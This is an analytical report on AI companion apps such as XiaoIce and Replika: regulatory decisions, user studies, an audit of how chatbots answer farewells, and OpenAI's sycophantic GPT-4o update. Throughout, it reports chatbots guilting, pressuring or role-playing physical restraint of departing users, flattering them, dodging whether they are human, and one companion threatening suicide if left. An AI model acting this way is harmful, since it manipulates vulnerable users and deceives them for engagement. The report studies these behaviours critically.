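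The closest thing to a test of the profile is a trial of the whole empathy module on the social network Weibo, which showed no significant change in turns per session. The average session had already reached 23 turns two years before Zhou and colleagues released the module. They take the growth in active users, from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, as proof that the module works, but they give no figure for users without it, so the growth could have had other causes.

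### Nine weeks with one user

The paper's main evidence of lasting relationships is a set of selected conversations. One man's conversations run from his first contact with XiaoIce to his 71st session, about nine weeks later. At first he tries out its functions. Within two weeks he is discussing a Japanese comic, and after four weeks he asks what kind of boys girls like. By the seventh week he talks to XiaoIce almost every day. In session 71 he reports that a woman has turned him down, and XiaoIce replies, "What a coincidence! Someone also refused me today." It then calls him smart, cute and handsome.

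These conversations document growing use and trust. They also contain plenty of relationship-seeking behaviour and some flattery, neither of which requires a profile. They don't show whether the man was better off after nine weeks. Zhou and colleagues do write that XiaoIce helped another user regain her confidence after a recent breakup with her boyfriend, but the evidence is a single late-night conversation with no follow-up.

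Other accounts are consistent with this but don't prove it. *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, a 2018 paper, mentions feedback from users who felt more positive and better supported. Chen (2021) interviewed Melissa, a 26-year-old in Beijing who confided in a XiaoIce boyfriend after a painful break-up. She considered therapy expensive and not necessarily effective.

Zhou and colleagues also cite some of XiaoIce's longest conversations as a sign of success. The longest text conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, about four a minute. They checked that the user was human. They add that, for the sake of users' health, each session ends after 30 minutes, which forces people to take small breaks.

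### The designers' own warnings

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues write that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, impossible to find in a human being, could give people unrealistic expectations, and that users might become addicted after chatting for a very long time. They ask whether a user should stay in control of the system if she is isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce, and answer that users should be in control unless they may harm themselves or others. If someone tries to start a long conversation at 2 a.m., XiaoIce can suggest going to bed.

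Their own examples don't always meet this standard. The man in the singing competition example had decided on his own to go to bed before the system brought up another topic. The designers also insist that users must never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. Yet when the man in the nine-week example asked in his first session whether XiaoIce was human, it answered, "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more." When he pressed it, it did not deny being a chatbot.

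XiaoIce's developers acknowledge that it learns about users' emotional lives, friends and colleagues, and say that users should decide who gets that information. They note that a man might tell his friends he missed a promotion but would be unlikely to tell telemarketers.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a commercial use for what XiaoIce learns. Rinna, the Japanese version, could send someone a grocery coupon when the conversation revealed a need. They report a "much higher conversion rate" than coupon markets or advertising campaigns achieved, but give no numbers. This is the paper's only evidence that XiaoIce changed what people did outside the chat, and it falls well short of showing manipulation. As with the WeightWatchers advertisements in ChatGPT, the need a person had just expressed may be enough to explain the result, without any stored profile. XiaoIce's designers openly combined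 a personal profile with an engagement target in a widely used system, but they never tested whether the profile led anyone to act against their own judgement.

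## Replika: an intimate memory, two regulatory orders and a sudden change

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, lets people decide what the companion will be to them, whereas XiaoIce's designers chose one character for all their Chinese users. Luka counts more than 42 million registered users, according to Ellerton (2026) in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, but De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, put the number of active users at 2.5 million.

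### What Luka stores and what it sells

Subscribers can make their Replika a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and roughly half of users have a romantic relationship with it. The companion also keeps a "diary" of its supposed thoughts, memories and feelings, according to the Time article *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025). If Colin found his divorce mentioned in the diary, he might believe someone had been thinking about him.

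Luka makes money from subscriptions and in-app purchases. When De Freitas and colleagues wrote, a subscription cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. *Replika AI Companion*, a product listing with prices from 3 December 2026, lists the Plus plan at $79.99 a year and Max at $89.99. The free plan covers only around 100 messages. Plus includes "full memory", which gives Luka a direct financial reason to make memory feel valuable.

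In a letter of May 2023, Luka told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that its database held everything users sent in the chat. The company said it used these messages to generate replies to the person who had written them and to create material for retraining the language model behind everyone's companion. The Garante summarised the letter in its later decision against Luka, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*.

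The training material consisted of users' reactions to replies (such as "love", "funny" or "offensive"), their ratings of whole conversations, and snippets of the surrounding chat. Luka said that it removed names, addresses and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets, and therefore used no personal data for training. Whether that is true depends on how well the removal works. A snippet about a divorce three weeks ago and an unpaid mortgage could still point to Colin if it also mentioned his village and his job. Luka also told the Garante that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing.

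### The order of February 2023

On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, with immediate effect. Journalists had tested Replika and reported that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies, and reviewers in the app stores had complained about sexual content. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, is mainly about children. Anyone could open an account with a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block users who said they were underage. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but its terms of service banned only children under 13 and allowed older teenagers to use it with a parent's permission.

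The Garante also considered Luka's advertising, which presented Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and work towards finding love. It found that these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people, adults as well as children, because they mostly act on a person's mood.

Luka blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on several conditions, including a clearer privacy policy, age checks and a way to report inappropriate replies. In February 2024 it brought formal charges over the state of the service on the day of the original order. Luka did not answer the charges or ask for a hearing, so its defence has to be reconstructed from the letters it sent in 2023.

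### Three breaches and a €5 million fine

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and must choose it before that use begins. The law lists six, including consent, a contract with the person, and the company's legitimate interests. Luka's policy said only that the company processed data when this was necessary for the service, when users had consented, or when the law otherwise authorised it. The policy did not connect any of these grounds to a particular use, and gave no basis for training the model.

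In its letters, Luka cited its contract with users as the legal basis for the chat itself and legitimate interest as the basis for training. It supplied an assessment of the service's risks to users' data, but the document was undated, so it couldn't prove that Luka had chosen these bases before February 2023. The assessment also lacked the three-step test that a company must carry out when it claims a legitimate interest. The Garante found a breach because Luka had not identified its legal bases in time. It left the validity of the bases Luka named later to a separate inquiry.

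Luka also argued that it did not collect special category data, because users who mention such data do so spontaneously and thereby give explicit consent. If that were correct, the better a companion was at drawing out confidences, the more of them the company could legally use. The 2023 order had cited the GDPR's article on special category data, but the formal charges left it out, and the 2025 decision does not rule on Luka's argument.

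The second breach concerned transparency. Companies must tell people, in clear and accessible language, what they do with personal data, why, and for how long. In February 2023 Luka's policy was available only in English. It did not distinguish between using data for chatting and using it for training, give any storage period or make clear that the service was for adults only. It also led users to believe that Luka transferred their data to the United States and made automated decisions about them, though Luka said it did neither in the legal sense. Luka replied that it kept data for as long as it deemed reasonably necessary to give users a "safe, enjoyable and successful experience", and that it had since updated the policy. The Garante agreed that later versions had fixed several faults, but in April 2025 the policy was still only in English, still gave no storage periods, and could still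 mislead people about transfers.

For the third breach, the lack of age checks, the Garante relied on data minimisation, which allows a company to process only the data it needs for its purpose, and data protection by design, which requires it to build safeguards into a product from the start. Since Luka said Replika was for adults, it had no need for children's data. Luka claimed that its mobile app had kept out under-18s even before the order and that adult content was behind a paywall, but the Garante found no age check in place on the date of the order.

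Luka later began asking for a date of birth and making rejected users wait 24 hours before trying again. The Garante's technical staff found that people could avoid the wait by using a private browser window and a different email address. A child who had lied about their age to register could also enter their real date of birth afterwards and keep the account. The Garante dropped a related charge about children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer the service to minors.

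In a press release of 19 May 2025, the Garante announced that it had fined Luka €5 million and opened a new inquiry into how the company trains its model. The inquiry covers what kinds of data Luka uses, how it assesses the risks and whether it anonymises the data. The decision also gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults. Luka appealed, and no ruling on the appeal appears to have been published.

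None of the three breaches is about manipulation. The Garante discussed emotional risk mainly in the part of its 2025 decision on age checks, where it wrote that children faced a particularly high risk because the technology was new and the conversations were highly sensitive. It also mentioned foreign press reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot. It did not examine whether Replika uses what it remembers to influence adults. If Colin lived in Italy, the decision would entitle him to a policy in his own language that told him how long Luka keeps his data. It would not limit how his companion could use the fact of his divorce, although the EU has separate rules on manipulative AI.

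### "Let's change the subject"

The 2023 order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to remove any feature. Luka nevertheless responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. This paid feature had let people flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. A companion that had returned a user's advances the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

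For researchers, this was a natural experiment, an event they did not control that changed conditions for many people at a known moment. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the emotional tone of each post and to search for words associated with mental health problems.

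| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts with the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points on average. Over the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by one point, and around another Replika update, in June 2023, it fell by four. So neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise.

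The removal almost certainly caused the outcry, but it is less clear how much harm it did. Posts on Reddit come from people who feel strongly enough to write, and someone who was already depressed may just have had a new reason to mention it. Fewer than one in a hundred posts contained the mental health terms, and five times as many mentioned refunds. The software also made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts it had labelled as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. Of the 100 posts, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika, and 40 to losing it altogether. Those 40 are the best evidence that some users were grieving for a companion, since a customer who had only lost a paid feature would be unlikely to describe it that way.

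Two surveys in the same paper suggest why the reaction was so strong. In the first, 101 users recruited on Reddit rated their relationships with their Replika and with various people, brands and apps. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and more satisfied with the relationship. Only a close family member scored higher. These users were unusual, though, in that they felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands.

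In the second survey, 120 users imagined that various things they were fond of had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of mourning, they rated the loss of their Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected to be just as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika, but to mourn the Replika more. Luka's chief executive had helped post the survey in the company's official communities, where devoted users are likely to gather.

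The researchers then randomly assigned 320 users of various companion apps to imagine either an update that changed nothing or one that made their companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Average mourning was 8 out of 100 with no change and 51 with a cold companion. Letting users return to the old version reduced this only to 39. In a similar experiment, improvements also increased mourning. It rose only from 14 to 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, but to 40 when it became able to love hundreds of other users at the same time. Participants in both experiments were predicting how they would feel about an imaginary update, and their predictions may be wrong.

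People mourned the cold companion in the experiment even though it was otherwise unchanged and so presumably still remembered the user. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged that a change of personality or morals alters who someone is more than memory loss does. This supports the rival explanation for dependence, that warmth matters more than memory. But these experiments don't show how much memory contributes, because no one in them imagined a companion that stayed warm and forgot everything.

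The 2023 change shows how much power a company has over people attached to its product. Luka could change overnight what many of its users regarded as a partner, and it alone decided who would get the old version back. Users can threaten to cancel, but cancelling means losing the companion completely. There is no sign that Luka set out to exploit this in 2023, when the change brought it demands for refunds. Still, a company could use the same attachment to raise prices or get people to accept new uses of their data. Replika now warns against emotional dependence and limits explicit romantic content, according to the company's statements in Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026). The article adds that, judging by users' forums, people still develop feelings for their companions.

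### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka. The FTC enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

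According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the complaint alleges that Luka aimed advertisements at vulnerable people and promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical study had confirmed. Some advertisements allegedly misstated research or carried testimonials from invented users, with real people's social media handles attached to make them look genuine.

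The groups' remaining allegations concern design. They say that Luka made Replika as human-like as possible and that this leads users into unhealthy attachments. They also describe sales techniques, which Chow reports in more detail. A companion sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and a user who taps on it is offered a paid subscription. Companions also allegedly suggest upgrading at especially emotional or sexually charged points in a conversation. If this is true, it comes closer to manipulation than anything in the Italian decisions, because it exploits moments when users are vulnerable. Replika did not respond to Time's requests for comment.

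Encode accused Luka of exploiting users for their personal data as well as their time and money. But the sales techniques, like the gems and levels in other apps, need little stored data. Software can recognise an emotional moment from the last few messages. Attachment may not depend on much stored data either. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika gave users presents and started conversations about confessing love, and some users became attached within two weeks, before a companion could have learned much about them.

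The FTC has apparently taken no public action on the complaint, but later in 2025 it opened a wider inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Tech Justice Law Project welcomed the inquiry, which covers seven companies. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids* does not name Luka among them.

### What users say they gain

Many users would object that this account leaves out how Replika has helped them. Sarah Trainor, whom Luka quotes on its website, credits her companion, Bud, with helping her through the pandemic and personal losses, and with teaching her to give and accept love again. Luka naturally chooses its happiest customers for testimonials, but users have also described similar benefits to researchers. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies by Skjuve and colleagues (2021) and Ta and colleagues (2020) in which users reported less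 loneliness and greater well-being, and one by Maples and colleagues (2024) in which some reported fewer suicidal thoughts.

Studies of this kind rely on what current users say about themselves. People who found Replika useless or upsetting have mostly left, so researchers are less likely to reach them. De Freitas and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on harm, including work on dependence by Xie, Pentina and Hancock (2023). Lonely or anxious people may be more likely to download a companion, and a survey of users can't separate that from the companion's effects. Another study that De Freitas led in 2024 provides some causal evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, but it does not establish whether people who feel less lonely with a chatbot also come to depend on it.

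The same qualities in a companion chatbot may both benefit users and make them vulnerable. Kuletskaya (2026), in *Близость по запросу*, a column for Kommersant FM, describes a recent study in the journal *Psychology & Marketing* that analysed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions about Replika and surveyed 600 Americans who use it. The more caring and responsive people found their companion, the higher they rated their own well-being, but the more they worried that the relationship was out of their control. Both results are correlations, and contented people may see more kindness in a chatbot. The worry was realistic, though, as users' experience of Replika in February 2023 showed.

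## Messages that keep users from leaving

When the nervous singer told XiaoIce he was going to bed, the system kept him talking for nine more turns. An app can try to delay a user who says goodbye before closing it, because the user is still there to read a reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

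Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on Replika's 2023 update, explains in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that users voluntarily signal they are about to leave when they say goodbye. This gives a company that earns money from engagement a reason to try to keep them in the conversation. Saying goodbye is also socially awkward, because users want to leave but also want to be polite.

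Most people don't say goodbye to a chatbot. The researchers searched existing conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl", and found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. The figure was 12% for both Flourish, a well-being app, and an earlier experiment on loneliness. But farewells became more common as conversations got longer, and at some of the longest lengths, more than half of conversations included one. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to signal that they are about to leave.

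### How six apps answered

The team tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai, Replika and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the chatbot's answer. They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then read the answers, drew up a list of six manipulative tactics and checked every answer against it.

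PolyBuzz used at least one of the tactics in 59.0% of its answers, Talkie in 57.0%, Replika in 31.0%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five was 37.4%. Flourish never used any. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match its results. A later summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), puts it at over one-third.)

| Tactic | Share of manipulative answers | Example |
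|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | "You're leaving already?" |
| Claiming to be hurt by the departure | 21.1% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | 15.5% | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm |
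| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Carrying on as though the user had not said it |

The shares add up to 107% because some answers combined tactics.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly, so they applied their rules consistently, but this doesn't show that the rules identify manipulation. The most common tactic was a mild remark like "You're leaving already?", which plenty of friends say without meaning to manipulate anyone. Even if none of those remarks counted as manipulation, at least 246 of the 1,000 answers from the five apps would still contain one of the other tactics.

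### What the chatbots knew about the user

The chatbots in the study had almost no information about their users. The researchers created a new Replika profile for every test and opened fresh conversations on the other apps, so that nothing carried over between conversations. A language model with no personal history played the user. When it said goodbye, the chatbot had only four short messages to draw on, and the pleas in the published examples don't use even those.

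This manipulation needed little or no personal data. Replika could have sent every one of these messages even if it had deleted everything it had stored about its users. That fits the rival explanation, that warmth and engagement optimisation cause much of what critics blame on memory.

A plea to stay can sound personal even if the chatbot has no profile of the user. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) describes a user who mentioned a nine o'clock curfew and got the reply, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." The chatbot needed only the user's message to write this. Some apps also try to keep users without using the chatbot at all. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five companion apps and found that HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters each time a user closes a chat.

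### Whether the messages work

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who talked for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a chatbot the team had built on GPT-4. When the time was up, participants chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

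In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Hurt at being left | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
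| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Missing something | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The most effective message was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It produced the paper's headline figure, a fourteenfold increase in engagement. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. People who got the manipulative message wrote about three more messages and stayed about 82 seconds longer.

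People who kept writing had usually not changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least one more message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, sometimes even after the chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm. One of them offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

The researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and tested statistically whether those feelings accounted for the extra conversation. Curiosity accounted for it after the "one more thing" message. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for extra time, which suggests that angry people replied quickly and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not account for any of the extra conversation. This analysis is weaker evidence than the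 experiment, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but could not assign the feelings. Still, the result for enjoyment counts against the most innocent explanation, that people stayed because they were having a good time.

A more basic weakness of the experiment is that the neutral reply ("Goodbye and take care…") closes the conversation, while all the others leave it open. A harmless question, such as what the person was having for dinner, might also have drawn a message or two, but no group received one. So the results don't separate the effect of emotional pressure from that of an unfinished exchange. Participants were also told to say goodbye, and to a chatbot they had just started using.

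A version with another 1,160 people compared 5 minutes of prior conversation with 15. The "one more thing" message worked again, and equally well after 5 minutes or 15. People who got it were more curious than those who didn't (about 68 out of 100, against 51), but enjoyed the conversation the same amount. Ten more minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a small difference, though, and curiosity is the motive least likely to depend on a relationship.

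### What it costs the company

Some participants in the first experiment complained on Reddit that the chatbot was "clingy" or "possessive", so the researchers measured the damage to the company. Claims of hurt and physical restraint did the most damage. They raised people's intention to quit, as the table shows, and their willingness to criticise the app to others rose from 35 to 62 and 67 respectively. People were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued, although the average was only 37 even for restraint.

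The "one more thing" message did not hurt the company on any of these measures, and it kept people in the chat longest. A company that tested its farewells for both engagement and complaints would therefore end up with the manipulative message that users object to least. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In his own data, however, people who read the message in the imaginary app rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. They may also have noticed more while answering a questionnaire than they would have during a chat. According to Harvard VPAL's summary, people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to let curiosity keep them in the chat, so noticing offers some protection.

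### What a shared history might add

Participants in these experiments had no history with the chatbot, so the results can't show whether a stored history makes a plea stronger. There is reason to expect that it does, especially when the plea relies on guilt. De Freitas and colleagues predicted that guilt would do little in a single short conversation, because people usually feel it within established relationships, and they think that longer or more intimate contact could strengthen tactics based on it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites earlier research in which Replika users described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Hiniker and colleagues quote a person who regenerates the reply when a companion begs not to be forgotten, then feels bad for erasing it.

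*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most detailed accounts. It draws on interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said that her Replika grew more endearing as it kept records and adapted to her. When she decided to delete the app after an exam, its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Her account suggests that memory builds attachment, which then makes an ordinary plea to stay hard to refuse, even if the plea doesn't mention any stored information.

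Another woman had told her Character.AI companion about her boyfriend. While she was visiting him, she said, it sent notifications such as "Oh, why are you with a person and not me right now?" This is closer to what critics fear, since the companion used something she had disclosed against her. But the messages did not clearly draw her back. She disliked the jealousy and had started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend" to keep the companion from acting jealous.

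A study of 16 volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted publicly about their companions, can't show how common any of this is or separate the effects of memory from those of a long conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tested eight leading models in conversations of up to 12 turns, describes how a chatbot can drift by small steps into a relationship it would have rejected at the start. This drift requires a long conversation but doesn't depend on a stored profile.

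An experiment could isolate the effect of memory by sending the same farewell from new accounts and from accounts with months of history. Colin's history might make things worse if the companion pleaded with him to stay on evenings when it had recorded that he was lonely. The history might also help if the companion had a record of his early shift and told him to go to sleep.

### Designed, learned or copied

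De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the tactics come from and whether the companies knew about them. Somebody at HiWaifu must have decided to add a pop-up, but a language model may generate a sentence that nobody at the company decided to include.

The argument that these messages are there by design rests on companies' incentives and on the example of Flourish, whose maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. Flourish doesn't use such messages, which shows that a companion app can work without them. But it is only one app, and a wellness coach has less occasion for emotional exchanges than a chatbot playing a boyfriend.

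Some of the messages look copied from fiction, such as those in which a chatbot narrates grabbing someone's arm. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI all offer large numbers of role-play characters. The worst message in Chen and Hiniker's study came from a Character.AI companion that one user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. When another user tried to break up with it, it answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The message frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Role-play can't fully explain the tactics, however, because Replika offers a single companion under Luka's control and still used them in 31% of its answers.

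Models can also develop a tendency to encourage attachment before any companion company adapts them. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four general-purpose models on 368 emotionally charged prompts, and all four reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Further training on users' approval could strengthen this tendency without anyone intending it.

The audit gives weak evidence that companies did not deliberately tune their farewell messages. The two most common tactics, suggesting that the user is leaving too soon and claiming to be hurt, kept people chatting for the shortest time in the experiment. A company that had tested its messages on users would probably have found that appealing to curiosity worked better and used it more. The evidence is weak because attached users may respond to guilt far more than people with no attachment to the chatbot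 do.

Rauh and colleagues define a dark pattern as a design that benefits the company at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not the company intended it. That definition seems right from the perspective of a user trying to end a conversation. The origin still matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, since a company can quickly delete an instruction but may have to retrain a model to remove a learned behavior. Luka says that Replika now warns users against emotional dependence. No one appears to have repeated the audit, so it is unclear whether Replika has also become less likely to pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

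## Training on user approval: a flattering ChatGPT update and a simulated experiment

Training on users' approval makes whatever earned that approval more common, including flattery. Even simple thumbs-up ratings can teach a model which people respond to which treatment when the prompt contains the rater's own messages and profile.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward

The developer first collects user reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, heart emojis or simply a further message. It then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict how likely a reply is to get a good reaction. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

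Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the procedure does to flattery. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case, a model that gave reply *y* to input *x* with probability *p*(*y*|*x*) before training gives it afterwards with probability

*p*′(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*,*y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, β measures how hard the developer optimises for it, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Colin asks about the motorbike, and the untrained model answers "Treat yourself" 20% of the time and "Ring the bank first" 80% of the time. If the first reply scores 1 and the second 0, training with β = 1 raises "Treat yourself" to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. In general, agreement with a user's mistake becomes more common when the agreeing replies have a higher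 average value of e^(β*r*) than the correcting ones. If a model almost never agrees with the mistake before training, one round changes it little.

The *x* in the formula stands for everything in the prompt, including any memory profile, which allows one model to treat two users differently. If people who want a lot of reassurance rate "Treat yourself" higher than other people do, the model can learn to say it often when a profile describes such a person and rarely when it doesn't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model has less opportunity to learn this from paid raters. It usually has no information about the person who will rate its response, so it can only learn what works on raters in general.

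### Chai's live test

Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai, tried a simple version of this on its own users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the chatbot write four candidate replies to each message and used a reward model to pick one, without retraining the chatbot. They tested three reward models for 30 days, each on its own group of new users, and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

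| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 100 of every 1,000 newcomers would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best reward model raised that number to about 130. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

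The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back. This casts some doubt on the view of XiaoIce's designers, who take long conversations as a sign of a good companion. Irvine and colleagues did not measure flattery or whether users were better off.

The gains also needed very little personal data. When the team gave the reward model the last 512 tokens of a conversation (a token is a word or part of one) instead of the last 256, conversations did not get longer. A few recent messages were apparently enough to choose a reply that would keep an average user talking.

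### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. It finished the release on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that go with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

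OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an ordinary part of training. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward signal based on those clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

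That can happen even when no single signal is faulty. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 90% of the total and predicted thumbs-up for the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the primary signal counts for only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

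In its second explanation, OpenAI listed "candidate improvements to better incorporate" memory among the changes that may have contributed to the sycophancy, but did not describe them. It also reported that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. Critics of memory sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from the episode. OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it gives no figures.

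Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI counts thumbs-up clicks in such tests, so it was partly judging the update by the same feedback it had just trained the model to get. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

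The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation, such as a choice of personalities. It did not address in either explanation whether the update flattered some users more than others.

### How much people reward flattery

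OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to approve of agreeable replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) supports this assumption. The 11 chatbot models in the study affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the sycophantic ones.

The preference for agreeable replies looks much weaker in the data that developers train on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three sets of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers rating for Anthropic, 8.6 on the public voting site Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 among annotators recruited in five countries. People often preferred agreement because the user was right.

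The averages hide a large difference. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the international annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Companion apps receive many claims about relationships, and Chatbot Arena's voters probably resemble the people who click thumbs-up in an app, because they are ordinary users choosing what they like.

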